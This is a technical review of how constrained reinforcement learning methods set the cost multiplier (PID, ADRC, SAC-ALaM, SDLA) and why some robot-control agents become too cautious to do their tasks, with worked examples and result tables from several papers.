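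Two further tests raised the budget partway through training, from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 in CarButton1. Without the derivative term, cost climbed quickly and overshot the new limit; adding the term made cost rise more gradually and overshoot less.

All of these tests used K_I = 1, the highest gain in the DoggoGoal2 sweep and one at which returns suffered. The sweep did not use the derivative term. So the experiments show that the derivative term can reduce overshoot under a fast integral controller, but they provide little evidence of how much it adds to a well-tuned proportional-integral controller.

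### Gains that do not depend on the scale of reward

A controller tuned for one task may fail on another because the rewards are larger. Since λ has to grow in proportion to the rewards, the gains K_P, K_I and K_D must too. If rewards rise tenfold and the gains stay the same, the controller responds as if its gains had been cut to a tenth. The balance between reward and cost can also shift within a single run as the agent learns.

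Stooke and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the cost part of each policy update by a factor β:

update direction = (1 − u) × ∇J_r − u × β × ∇J_c

β = length of ∇J_r / length of ∇J_c

The gradients ∇J_r and ∇J_c point in the directions in parameter space that raise return and cost fastest. Suppose the reward gradient has length 2 and the cost gradient has length 8, so β = 0.25. At λ = 1, u is one half, and the reward and cost parts of the update each have length 1. If the rewards become ten times larger, the reward gradient has length 20 and β rises to 2.5. Each part then has length 10, so the two remain balanced.

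The factor also moves the optimal multiplier towards 1. When the agent has reached the best trade-off, the reward gradient equals λ* times the cost gradient. The ratio of their lengths, β, is then λ*, so β already weights the cost correctly and λ only has to be 1. In the two-route example, moving from the slow route to the fast one adds 8 to the return and 50 to the cost. This gives β = 8 / 50 = 0.16, the optimal multiplier found earlier.

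To test the idea, Stooke and colleagues trained agents in PointGoal1 with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, while keeping K_I at 0.001 and K_P at 0.1. Costs and returns were nearly identical at all three scales with β, but followed very different courses without it. Tests with other gains, and with integral control in DoggoGoal2, gave similar results.

The runs without β also confirmed the explanation. Under integral control, agents learned in the same way with K_I = 0.1 and rewards multiplied by 10, K_I = 0.01 and ordinary rewards, and K_I = 0.001 and rewards multiplied by 0.1.

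Stooke and colleagues also tried setting β to the ratio of how much a reward-only update and a cost-only update would each change the agent's behaviour. This worked, but the learning curves matched less closely than when β was based on gradient lengths. Both versions make gains chosen for one reward scale more likely to work at another, but the gains still have to be chosen.

### What the theory leaves open

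The spring equation describes continuous training with exact gradients and a cost that must equal the budget. Real training uses noisy batches, updates the policy in discrete steps, and treats the budget as an upper limit. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis to future work, including how to choose the gains and whether feedback could replace the requirement that λ change slowly. Even in the equation, convergence requires positive friction in every direction the policy can move, and the proportional term adds friction only in directions that change the cost.

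Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, filled part of this gap for proportional-integral control. They prove that, under standard conditions, training that starts close enough to a local solution converges to it if K_P is large enough and the step sizes are small enough. Above a threshold value of K_P, the oscillations near the solution disappear. But a very large K_P makes the problem ill-conditioned, which can slow convergence, as in the last row of the friction table. The right range depends on the solution, which is not known before training, so designers still have to tune K_P by experiment.

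The proof assumes one gradient step on the policy for each update of λ. Stooke and colleagues' version of PPO made eight passes through each batch before updating λ again. According to Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, when there are several steps per update, the equivalence with the penalty method holds only for the first step, and the rest optimise the ordinary Lagrangian with λ frozen. They recommend adding the quadratic penalty to the objective explicitly in that case.

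Stooke and colleagues give as the ideal that every policy during training stays within the budget, but no result guarantees this. The controller sets λ from costs the agent has already incurred, so some unsafe behaviour normally has to occur before λ rises. The derivative term shortens this delay, but it still needs cost to rise before it can respond. Achiam notes that some budgets represent a margin of safety around a catastrophe that must not happen even once. For these budgets, the constraint has to hold at all times, so the ordinary Lagrangian method is unsuitable because it oscillates. PID control makes the oscillations smaller, but it doesn't meet the requirement either, because it doesn't guarantee that each policy stays within the budget.

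## Have later controllers improved on PID?

Tests by other groups support the claim that PID control makes violations smaller, but are weaker evidence that it makes them less frequent. In OmniSafe's *Case Study*, the library's developers trained PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and two methods of other kinds on four tasks, for 10 million steps with five seeds. They measured the largest violations during training and how often cost stayed below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian did badly on both measures. PPO-PID markedly reduced the largest violations, but the developers report that cost stayed below the limit more often only for the two other methods.

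The results are shown as plots rather than violation rates, and the plots omit any data point more than three standard deviations from the mean. For example, if a method's costs average 25 with a standard deviation of 10, the plots omit an episode with a cost of 200, even though a test of extremes should count it.

Three papers from 2026 propose replacements for PID control and compare them with it. Their results depend partly on how well the researchers tuned the PID controller.

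### Estimating the disturbance

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which dates from 1998, treats everything the controller cannot model as a single disturbance. It estimates that disturbance from the system's recent behavior and adjusts its output to cancel it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, from January 2026, applies ADRC to λ, where the disturbance includes changes in the policy and noise in the measured cost.

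The method treats cost as if it were a moving object:

acceleration of cost = push − λ

Suppose λ is 2 and cost is accelerating at 1. The push is then 3, so λ must rise to 3 to stop the acceleration. A component called an observer keeps a smoothed estimate of the push, and its gain, ω, sets how quickly the estimate follows new measurements.

ADRC also replaces the fixed budget, d, with a target, r, that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually moves to d. If cost is steady at 60 at the start, the budget is 25 and the rate is 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 updates, 39 after 20 and 28 after 40. This avoids a sudden large penalty at the start. If cost starts at 5, the target rises gradually towards 25, so λ can penalise a fast rise in cost while the agent is still under budget.

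Two settings, a and b, determine how strongly λ responds to the gap between cost and target and to changes in that gap. The complete rule is:

λ = max(0, K_P (J − r) + K_I × (accumulated J − r) + K_D × (rise in J − rise in r) − r̈)

K_P = a + ωb, K_I = ωa, K_D = ω + b

The last term of the first line, r̈, is the acceleration of the target. The rule is PID control with a moving target and gains that depend on ω. During training, the program calculates a lower bound for ω from how abruptly cost has been changing, so the designer does not set the three gains directly. With a fixed target and a constant ω, the rule would be ordinary PID control, which includes the classic update as a special case.

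The experiments covered three robots (Ant, Car and Racecar) on four tasks each, with five seeds, 4 million steps per run and a budget of 25. With PPO, Ant rarely exceeded the budget under any of the three rules. The table shows the PPO results for Car and Racecar, each averaged over the four tasks.

| Robot | Rule for λ | Violation rate | Excess cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Classic | 68% | 29 | 50 |
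| Car | PID | 66% | 21 | 42 |
| Car | ADRC | 37% | 10 | 26 |
| Racecar | Classic | 74% | 36 | 58 |
| Racecar | PID | 74% | 39 | 61 |
| Racecar | ADRC | 54% | 21 | 39 |

(The paper defines its measure of size as an average over violating episodes, but the figures appear to add up only as an average over all episodes, which is excess cost.)

With the Car robot, PID made violations smaller but barely less frequent, as OmniSafe also found. With Racecar, PID did not help. ADRC did much better than PID with both robots, although its average cost over training still exceeded the budget. Results varied widely between seeds, and on CarButton the standard deviation of the violation rate was about 17 percentage points for both PID and ADRC.

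The abstract reports larger reductions, of up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in violation size and 67% in average cost. These figures match the results for a single setting in a tuning experiment, a = 0.01 with PPO on RacecarGoal, but another table in the paper lists the same results under TRPO on CarPush. In the five-seed runs above, ADRC's violation rate was about two-fifths lower than PID's with Car and a quarter lower with Racecar.

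In one test on CarCircle, final policies trained with TRPO each controlled the robot for 5,000 steps, for which the budget would allow 125 unsafe steps. The policy trained with the classic rule had 496, the PID policy 320 and the ADRC policy 132.

ADRC can slow learning. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, replacing PID with ADRC reduced the violation rate during training from 40% to 17% with PPO and from 39% to 1% with TRPO. Average training reward also fell, by 15% with PPO and 25% with TRPO. But in a separate test of final policies, the ADRC agents earned more than the PID agents, by 4% with PPO and 33% with TRPO.

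### Was PID a fair opponent?

The PID baseline used gains of K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01 on every task. ADRC also kept a and b fixed, but it chose ω automatically, which let the three gains adapt.

The baseline's gains look poor under ADRC's own model. If the acceleration of cost equals the push minus λ, a PID controller's swings die out only if K_P × K_D is greater than K_I. The baseline's product is 0.001, a tenth of its K_I. The baseline also measured the rise in cost over ten updates, which makes the derivative term up to ten times stronger when cost rises steadily, but even a tenfold increase would only make the product equal to K_I. ADRC meets the condition whenever a, b and ω are positive. Real policies may damp the swings somewhat themselves, so the calculation does not prove that the baseline was unstable, but it suggests that better gains were available.

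The experimenters reported results for varying K_D, but not the other two PID gains, K_P and K_I. On CarButton, raising K_D from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced excess cost from 65 to 43. On CarPush, raising it to 1 reduced the violation rate from 67% to 51% but increased excess cost from 13 to 19.

Another experiment removed one part of ADRC at a time, using PPO on RacecarGoal. The violation rate was 79% with PID and 33% with full ADRC. Removing the moving target or the adaptive ω gave rates of 54% and 65%, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which rate belongs to which removal. With either rate, PID gains combined with the moving target led to fewer violations than PID alone. A designer could add such a target to an existing PID controller without adding an observer.

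ADRC still needs tuning. On CarPush, PPO with ADRC at a = 1 had a violation rate of 86%, compared with 67% for PID and 46% for the classic rule. These tuning results are noisy. ADRC's default setting had a violation rate of 16% in the tuning runs but averaged 42% in the main five-seed experiment.

### A separate price for every state

PID and ADRC each produce one λ for the whole environment. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) argue that a uniform penalty can make an agent too cautious in safe places and still unsafe near hazards. Their method trains a neural network to output a multiplier λ(x) for each state x.

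The method also changes the constraint. It limits F(x), the discounted number of unsafe steps that the agent will take from state x onwards, and the experiments set this limit at 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is unsafe in one of every 1,000 steps has an F of about 0.1, whereas the usual budget allows 25 unsafe steps in 1,000.

An earlier method, FAC, also used a multiplier network and updated its parameters by gradient ascent on the violations, but training oscillated. A network makes oscillation worse because raising λ near a hazard also tends to raise it in similar states that are safe. As the policy starts to visit other states, new updates can also erase penalties that are still needed elsewhere.

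Zhang and colleagues stabilise the network in two ways: they add a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective, and they train the network towards an explicit target. They built the method on SAC, an off-policy algorithm, and call the result SAC-ALaM. With g(x) = F(x) − 0.1, training repeats these steps:

1. The cost critic estimates F(x) for a batch of stored states.
2. The policy update subtracts λ(x) g(x) + ½ρ g(x)² from the return. In states well below the limit, a floor on g(x) keeps the quadratic term from punishing the agent for being safe.
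3. After every 200 policy updates, the program calculates a new target for each multiplier, max(0, λ(x) + ρ g(x)), and takes five small gradient steps to bring the network closer to it.
4. If violations remain large, the penalty factor ρ grows by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

Suppose that λ(x) is 0.5, ρ is 2 and F(x) is 0.4, so g(x) is 0.3. The quadratic term adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the weight on cost, so the policy update immediately uses a weight of 1.1. The network then learns 1.1 as the new multiplier for that state. Since a quadratic penalty has the same effect as a proportional term, SAC-ALaM is in effect proportional-integral control applied separately in each state. If the tolerance were zero instead of 0.1, the multipliers' targets could never fall, because F cannot be negative.

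The convergence proof assumes that the network can represent any multiplier function and that each policy update finds an exact optimum. It also assumes that return is concave and F is convex in the policy, which may not hold for neural policies.

The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. Five of the methods combine SAC with a multiplier, and the table shows how they differ.

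| How the method stabilises λ | One λ | A λ for each state |
|---|---|---|
| No extra term | SAC-Lag | SAC-LagNet (the FAC method) |
| PID | SAC-PID | Not tested |
| Quadratic penalty | ASAC | SAC-ALaM |

SAC-Lag and SAC-LagNet oscillated strongly. SAC-PID and ASAC were steadier but often earned less reward. SAC-ALaM had the best combination of return and cost, averaged over the final tenth of training on all eight tasks. Before averaging, the experimenters rescaled each task's scores from the worst method to the best, so the gaps between methods depend on which ones they included. They reported learning curves and this rescaled average, but no figure for how much reward or safety SAC-ALaM gained over PID.

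Another test kept the quadratic penalty but replaced the explicit target with gradient ascent. Oscillations increased, which supports training the network with an explicit target. The multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, λ rose around obstacles, because the robot needed more distance to brake, and fell inside them, because the robot would leave them sooner. At high speed, SAC-LagNet assigned high risk almost everywhere.

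The comparison is weaker as a test of PID control. Zhang and colleagues list the settings of their own method but no gains for SAC-PID, so readers cannot judge how well they tuned it. They also did not combine PID with a multiplier network. SAC-ALaM's advantage over SAC-PID could therefore come from having a multiplier for each state, and PID might have stabilised the network just as well as the quadratic penalty did.

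### Smoothing the jump at the budget

Yu and colleagues published Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA) in November 2026. It starts from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian is zero when cost is below the budget and as high as possible when cost is above it. With a budget of 25 and a maximum λ of 10, a rise in cost from 24.9 to 25.1 would move the best λ from 0 to 10. The classic update avoids this jump by moving λ in small steps, but those steps can still cause oscillations as the policy responds.

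SDLA calculates a new λ from each batch of episodes by minimising a different function:

g(λ) = τ ln( average of exp((R_i − λC_i) / τ) ) + λ(d − c̄) + λ² / (2β)

R_i and C_i are the return and cost of episode i, and c̄ is the batch's average cost. The settings τ and β are 1 and 0.1 by default. The quadratic term guarantees a single best λ, which satisfies:

λ = β (c̄ + m(λ) − d), limited to the range from 0 to 10

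Here m(λ) is a weighted average cost that gives most weight to the episodes with the highest R − λC. Because m depends on λ, the program searches for the answer, discarding a third of the remaining range in each of 15 rounds.

If every episode has the same cost, m equals c̄, and with a budget of 25 the rule becomes λ = 0.1 × (2c̄ − 25). The multiplier is zero up to a cost of 12.5, half the budget, then rises linearly to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at 25.

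SDLA keeps no running total of past violations, so it behaves more like a proportional controller and may not settle at the budget. In the two-route example, the best mix of routes has an average cost of 25, and the correct λ, λ*, is 0.16. With its default settings, SDLA would set λ to 1 for that mix, about six times too high. For small problems with an entropy bonus, Yu and colleagues prove that the method can reach the optimum if β equals λ* / m(λ*). In the two-route example that value is 0.0064, but a designer would have to know λ* to calculate it. SDLA removes the step size for λ, but β still has to suit the scale of the rewards.

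### A higher reward at a lower cost

Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with PPO-PID on HASARD's six tasks at three levels, using five new SDLA runs and three archived PPO-PID runs in each of the 18 settings. SDLA's average cost was within the budget in all 18. PPO-PID's was within it in nine, but no miss was larger than 5% of the budget. SDLA had a lower cost than PPO-PID in every setting and a higher reward in 17, with a median gain of about 8%. A few settings show how much the gain varied:

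| Task and level | Budget | PPO-PID reward | PPO-PID cost | SDLA reward | SDLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic Venture 1 | 50 | 45.2 | 50.5 | 44.5 | 29.5 |
| Remedy Rush 1 | 5 | 38.2 | 4.9 | 39.1 | 2.7 |
| Remedy Rush 3 | 5 | 13.5 | 5.1 | 26.2 | 4.5 |
| Armament Burden 1 | 50 | 9.0 | 49.8 | 19.5 | 12.8 |

The Armament Burden result is surprising because ordinary PPO, which has no cost limit, earned only 9.7. The limit cannot have made more reward available, so the SDLA agents must have learned a better way to do the task. A penalty for carrying too much may have helped them discover how to deliver items, which would also explain why one run with a fixed penalty apparently reached about 16. The new runs may also have differed from the archived ones in ways unrelated to λ. Training PPO-PID again alongside SDLA would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

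PPO-PID also stayed so close to the budget that a target about 5% lower would probably have turned most of its misses into passes. The comparison did not include that version or a new search for PID gains, whereas Yu and colleagues tried six values of β and three of τ on a four-legged robot. SDLA's defaults earned the most reward in both tests.

The SDLA experiments also used five speed-limited tasks, but without a PID baseline. On the four-legged robot, SDLA exceeded the cost budget in 6.7% of logged updates, compared with 38.7% for PPO-Lagrangian, and earned almost the same reward. On a two-legged robot, SDLA exceeded it in 13.0% of updates and PPO-Lagrangian in 41.7%. The multiplier λ changed at least ten times as much per update under SDLA as under PPO-Lagrangian, so a steadier λ does not explain SDLA's steadier cost.

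Part of SDLA's advantage comes from applying the penalty early. A simpler version, which compares only the weighted cost m with the full budget, exceeded the budget in 52.9% of updates on the four-legged robot. Comparing m with half the budget reduced this to 24.8%, still well above SDLA's 6.7%. Using the current average cost therefore seems to help beyond what a fixed margin achieves.

### Which gains have other groups reproduced?

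PID's advantage over the classic update has the widest support. PID had lower cumulative violations in CRAX, which agrees with OmniSafe's result, and Zhang and colleagues saw smaller fluctuations with PID. The Racecar results show that the advantage is not universal, and Zhang and colleagues cite work by Spoor and colleagues as evidence that PID often fails to outperform the classic update.

The improvements reported for ADRC, SAC-ALaM and SDLA come from the papers that introduced them. Zhang and colleagues did not use ADRC as a baseline, and Yu and colleagues used neither ADRC nor SAC-ALaM, so these experiments do not show how the three methods rank against one another. A fairer comparison with PID would search over all three of its gains and give it a moving target and a small margin below the budget.

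## Why do some agents become too cautious to do the task?

A better controller can make the cost steadier, but some agents respond to penalties by no longer attempting the task, as the Doom agent did when it stopped moving, and not all of them recover. Early penalties may distort what the agent learns later, the cost critic may overestimate the cost of a safe route, or the penalty weight λ may stay high after the cost has fallen. More than one of these can happen in the same run.

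### Early penalties that training does not undo

Agents can overfit early data in a way that damages the rest of their learning, a tendency that Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, with no cost limit. After the first 100 steps, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone, then resumed normal training. Almost a million steps later, the agent still had not recovered.

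In a second experiment, an agent that updated its networks nine times per step learned poorly, but a fresh agent that started with the first agent's stored experience improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The data was good enough, but the first agent's networks had lost the ability to learn from it. Nikishin and colleagues therefore reset some or all of the networks' parameters at intervals and kept the stored experience. On a set of control tasks, this raised the average score of the off-policy algorithm SAC, excluding the best and worst quarters of runs, from 501 to 656.

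Mani and colleagues argue that safety penalties worsen the bias because they also discourage the agent from collecting new data. Their main example is the ordinary agent on the grid island. It had no action for standing still, so it stayed near the start by moving back and forth between squares until the 100-step limit ended the episode. It gave every square a low value, whereas the agent that received its distance to the nearest water gave low values to squares beside the water and high values to squares three steps away.

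When Mani and colleagues reset the ordinary agent's networks during training, the agent failed far more often and performed little better. Resetting erases the networks' excess caution, but also what they have learned about danger, so the agent has to repeat some of its mistakes. A fresh network also learns little about the rest of the island from stored experience of a few squares near the start.

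One experiment used CPO, a method designed to keep every policy update within a cost budget, to train a simulated hand to turn a pen to a target orientation. Dropping the pen incurred a cost of 1 and could happen only once per episode, so a budget of 0.1 allowed a drop in one episode in ten. With smaller budgets, the hand dropped the pen less often but also earned less reward, and at 0.01 it stopped moving.

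Mani and colleagues attribute this caution to overfitting on early failures. The test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. A hand that is still learning to turn a pen will probably drop it more than once in 100 episodes, so constrained policy optimization (CPO) would suppress movement even if the networks had learned nothing misleading.

### Estimating the steps until the next cost

The remedy that Mani and colleagues propose is to give the policy an explicit estimate of how close it is to trouble. A separate network, the steps-to-cost model, outputs a probability for each range of steps until the next cost. Training adds four operations:

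1. After each episode, the program labels every state with the number of steps that passed before the agent reached an unsafe state. If it never reached one, the label is the maximum, which is 80 steps in the Safety Gym tasks and 40 elsewhere.
2. The program stores the labelled states and discards the oldest ones.
3. The model learns to predict the labels, grouped into bins of four steps.
4. The policy receives the model's output as an extra input.

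If recent policies usually hit a hazard within four steps of a certain state, the model puts most of its probability for that state in the bin for the fewest steps to a hazard. The policy receives this prediction as an extra input, while the reward, cost and budget stay the same. The prediction helps the policy tell dangerous states from safe ones, so a penalty at the water's edge need not lower the value of the whole island.

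Mani and colleagues added the model to several algorithms and trained each version with five seeds. The table shows results for CPO and TRPO-PID, which combines TRPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. In SafeMetaDrive, the agent drives through traffic and each collision has a cost.

| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with model | TRPO-PID | TRPO-PID with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and pen | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 | 4,809 | 5,963 |
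| | Drops in training | 6,667 | 4,797 | 6,629 | 5,311 |
| SafeMetaDrive | Success rate | 9% | 47% | 8% | 12% |
| | Total cost in training | 2,715 | 1,997 | 2,471 | 2,001 |
| PointGoal1 | Return | 6.3 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| | Cost rate | 0.0161 | 0.0149 | 0.0109 | 0.0107 |
| PointButton1 | Return | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| | Cost rate | 0.0164 | 0.0153 | 0.0113 | 0.0108 |

The model improved every measure, but results varied widely between runs. For example, when CPO used the model in SafeMetaDrive, its success rate had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

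Excess caution explains the Safety Gym results less well. The budget there was 10 per episode of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.010. Every version exceeded that rate over training as a whole, so on average none left budget unused. Their low returns probably came at least as much from a lack of skill as from caution, and the model may have helped mainly by making hazards easier to learn about.

CPO did not improve when the policy received a simpler signal, only the estimated likelihood that it would reach an unsafe state. Mani and colleagues attribute this to CPO's cost critic, which already contains that information. Their own model also wrongly rates the start of a long one-way track that ends in danger as safe, because the danger is many steps away, even though the agent can no longer avoid it.

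### How an overestimated cost closes off a good route

A cost critic that overestimates the cost of a safe route can also make an agent too cautious. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents have a stricter kind of budget, which limits the average cost of the worst episodes instead of the average over all episodes. This quantity is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

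CVaR_α(C) = E[ C | C is among the highest share α of outcomes ]

At α = 0.05, it is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes.

The test case is Guarded Maze, a grid world with two routes to a goal. A guard stands on the short route in some episodes, and the agent cannot see in advance which ones. The budget is 5, and the figures below assume that the guard appears 15% of the time.

| Route | Cost | Average cost | Average of worst 5% |
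|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 without the guard, 20 with the guard | 4.7 | 20 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both routes meet an ordinary budget, and the short one earns more reward because the agent loses a point for each of its first 32 steps. Only the long route meets the CVaR budget. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, so an agent that takes the long route scores at least −16, compared with −32 for one that never arrives (ignoring a small bonus in one corner of the grid).

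McCarthy and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times for 500,000 steps. SAC-Lagrangian, which uses an ordinary budget, learned the short route every time. WCSAC, which uses the CVaR budget, found the long route in only six of its ten runs, and in only three when the guard appeared 10% of the time. The other WCSAC agents got stuck and took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues infer that the critic overestimated the cost of the long route, so the agent stopped exploring in that direction.

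Their alternative, optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC), encourages the agent to explore where its critics disagree. It trains several cost critics from different starting parameters and chooses exploratory actions using a deliberately low estimate:

low estimate = average of the critics − β × their standard deviation

Suppose two critics estimate the CVaR of the long route at 4 and 8. The average is 6, which is over the budget, so a cautious agent would avoid the route. The standard deviation is 2, and the maze experiments used β = 2, so the low estimate is 6 − 2 × 2 = 2 and the agent tries the route. Its experience there moves both estimates towards the true cost of 4. ORAC also uses a deliberately high estimate of reward, and it limits how far the exploratory actions can differ from those of the main policy.

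ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the guard at 15% and in eight at 10%. Its main advantage over WCSAC was that it succeeded more often. The reported training times count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without those runs, WCSAC found the route faster at 15%, in about 180,000 steps compared with ORAC's 230,000, while ORAC was faster at 10%, in about 204,000 steps compared with WCSAC's 250,000.

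The benefit was smaller in Safety-Gymnasium. In PointGoal1, with a CVaR budget on the worst quarter of episodes, ORAC earned a reward of 32.8 and WCSAC earned 32.1 at the same average cost. This difference is well within the spread between runs.

Agents that explore optimistically can still be too cautious. In a simulated overtaking task in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), a version of ORAC ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 test drives, while the paper's own method, COX-Q, never did. ORAC had 97 collisions and COX-Q had 99. Among drives that did not time out, ORAC collided in 8.7% and COX-Q in 5.0%, so ORAC's collision count was low largely because so many of its drives timed out.

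ORAC ended up overcautious even though it explored more dangerously, with 3,215 collisions and off-road incidents during training compared with 1,665 for COX-Q. Li and colleagues attribute COX-Q's better result to choosing exploratory actions that should both raise reward and lower cost. They trained each agent only once, with a cost limit close to zero, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

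### When the critic underestimates cost

There is more direct evidence for the opposite error, in which cost critics underestimate costs. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' estimates in CPO and PID Lagrangian with the actual discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found that the estimates were consistently too low.

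The critic can underestimate costs even if its errors are random. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. A policy trained to reduce cost picks the action with the lower estimate, which is 8 unless both are 12. That estimate averages 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 12 = 9, which is below the true cost. Because the critic learns partly from its own estimates for later states, the error spreads to earlier states.

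When the critic underestimates cost, the agent is drawn towards hazards, so at first it is not cautious enough. In a method such as PPO-Lagrangian, the same error may later make the agent too cautious. The method updates λ, the weight on cost, using measured cost, so violations that the critic failed to predict increase that weight everywhere, including in places where the critic was right.

Gao and colleagues propose a correction called memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), which adds an extra cost near states where the agent has recently been unsafe. The program stores compressed copies of unsafe states and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones. The closer the match, the larger the extra cost c′. The critic then learns from c + βc′ instead of the real cost c alone.

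A surcharge that was too large would make the agent avoid safe places as well. MICE therefore adjusts β after each update:

β ← γⁿ × max(0, β − α × error / c′)

The error is the critic's estimate minus the discounted cost observed in sampled episodes, α is the learning rate, and γⁿ shrinks the surcharge over training. If β starts at 0.5, with α = 0.1 and c′ = 0.2, then before γⁿ is applied, an estimate 1 too low raises β to 1 and an estimate 1 too high lowers it to 0.

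Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight tasks with six seeds and a budget of 25. It reduced violations compared with PID Lagrangian while earning a similar or higher return in most tasks, and the critic's error approached zero. Replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered returns, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. Raising the critic's cost estimates by the same amount everywhere therefore worked less well than correcting them near hazards.

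Li and colleagues also measured underestimates early in training, in navigation tasks where costs are rare, and consider them the main obstacle there. Untrained cost critics therefore probably don't normally overestimate costs. Overestimation is more likely in methods that build in pessimism, such as WCSAC. Li and colleagues compared several off-policy methods in navigation, including some with deliberately cautious critics. Only COX-Q's error consistently converged to zero, while the other methods were too pessimistic or unstable.

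### A penalty that outlasts the violations

Even with accurate critics, the multiplier can prolong caution, because the violations accumulated in λ take time to come off after cost has fallen.

In this example, an agent has learned to collect rewards but not to avoid hazards. It can pursue reward, for a return of 20 and a cost of 100, or stand still, for a return and cost of zero. Pursuing reward is better than standing still only if λ is below 20 / 100 = 0.2. The table assumes a budget of 25, a step size of 0.002 and a policy that changes gradually. The last column shows what λ would be for the same costs with an added proportional term (K_P = 0.004).

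| Update | Cost | λ, ordinary update | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Cost returns to the budget by update 6, but λ stays at 0.2 or higher until update 14. With 30 episodes per update, the agent stands still for 210 episodes. With the proportional term, the agent starts moving two updates earlier because the term turns negative when cost is under budget. In real training, the term would also shorten the standstill by reducing early violations.

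λ tends to fall more slowly than it rises because cost cannot go below zero. An idle agent is only 25 under budget, whereas a reckless one can be hundreds over. Ordinary PPO's cost in CarButton1 is about 400, so each update at that level takes 375 / 25 = 15 idle updates to undo. With a budget of 5, it would take 395 / 5 = 79.

Putting a ceiling on λ may not make it fall sooner. If the program limits λ but keeps adding violations to the total used to compute it, λ stays at the ceiling until that total has come back down. Control engineers call this integral wind-up. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) prevents it by freezing the total whenever λ is at its limit and the latest cost would push it further. If the ordinary update in the table had a ceiling of 0.3, λ would still take until update 14 to fall below 0.2 without this rule, but only until update 8 with it.

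A multiplier that stays high from earlier updates cannot explain why the CPO-trained hand stopped moving, because CPO recalculates its multiplier at every update. It also doesn't explain permanent caution in a Lagrangian agent, because λ eventually falls to zero if measured cost stays under budget.

### How caution sustains itself

An agent can stay too cautious indefinitely if its caution keeps it from learning that the caution is unnecessary. Suppose the critic estimates the cost of a route at 8 when the true cost is 4, and each trip moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining way towards the true cost. After 14 trips, the estimate would be below 5. But an agent that avoids every route with an estimate above 5 never makes the first trip, so the estimate stays at 8.

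An agent that overestimates a route's constraint cost may never correct the mistake, because it avoids the route and so doesn't observe the real cost. An underestimate is easier to correct because the agent tends to take the route and incur the real cost, though this causes some accidents.

The multiplier, λ, can make the problem worse. WCSAC updates λ from the critic's estimate, as Li and colleagues note, so an overestimate can keep λ high even when the agent is doing nothing unsafe. λ may then never fall, as it eventually does in PPO-Lagrangian, to a level that lets the agent act less cautiously.

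Randomness in the agent's actions produces some new experience, but often too little. If reaching an unexplored route takes ten unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 20%, the agent will succeed about once in ten million attempts. Deliberate exploration such as ORAC's finds the route sooner but gives up some protection against real hazards. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes this trade-off as inherent. In its experiments, more pessimism during learning made the agent's compliance with the constraint more robust but left less room to explore.

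### When the budget leaves nothing better

An agent that earns little reward may be doing what its budget requires. In Guarded Maze, the long route is correct under the CVaR budget, even though SAC-Lagrangian earns more by taking the short route. If that budget were 3 instead of 5, even the long route would exceed it. An agent that stayed within budget could then reach the goal in fewer than 4% of episodes, whatever mix of routes it used, and the WCSAC agents that took neither route would be close to optimal.

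A more realistic case is CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent keeps a building comfortable while limiting its demand on the electricity grid. Power cuts occur at random, so a prudent agent keeps energy in the battery. McCarthy and colleagues set a cost limit of 720 per simulated month. For ORAC and WCSAC, they applied this limit to the worst 5% of months.

| Method | Reward | Average cost | Average of worst 5% |
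|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

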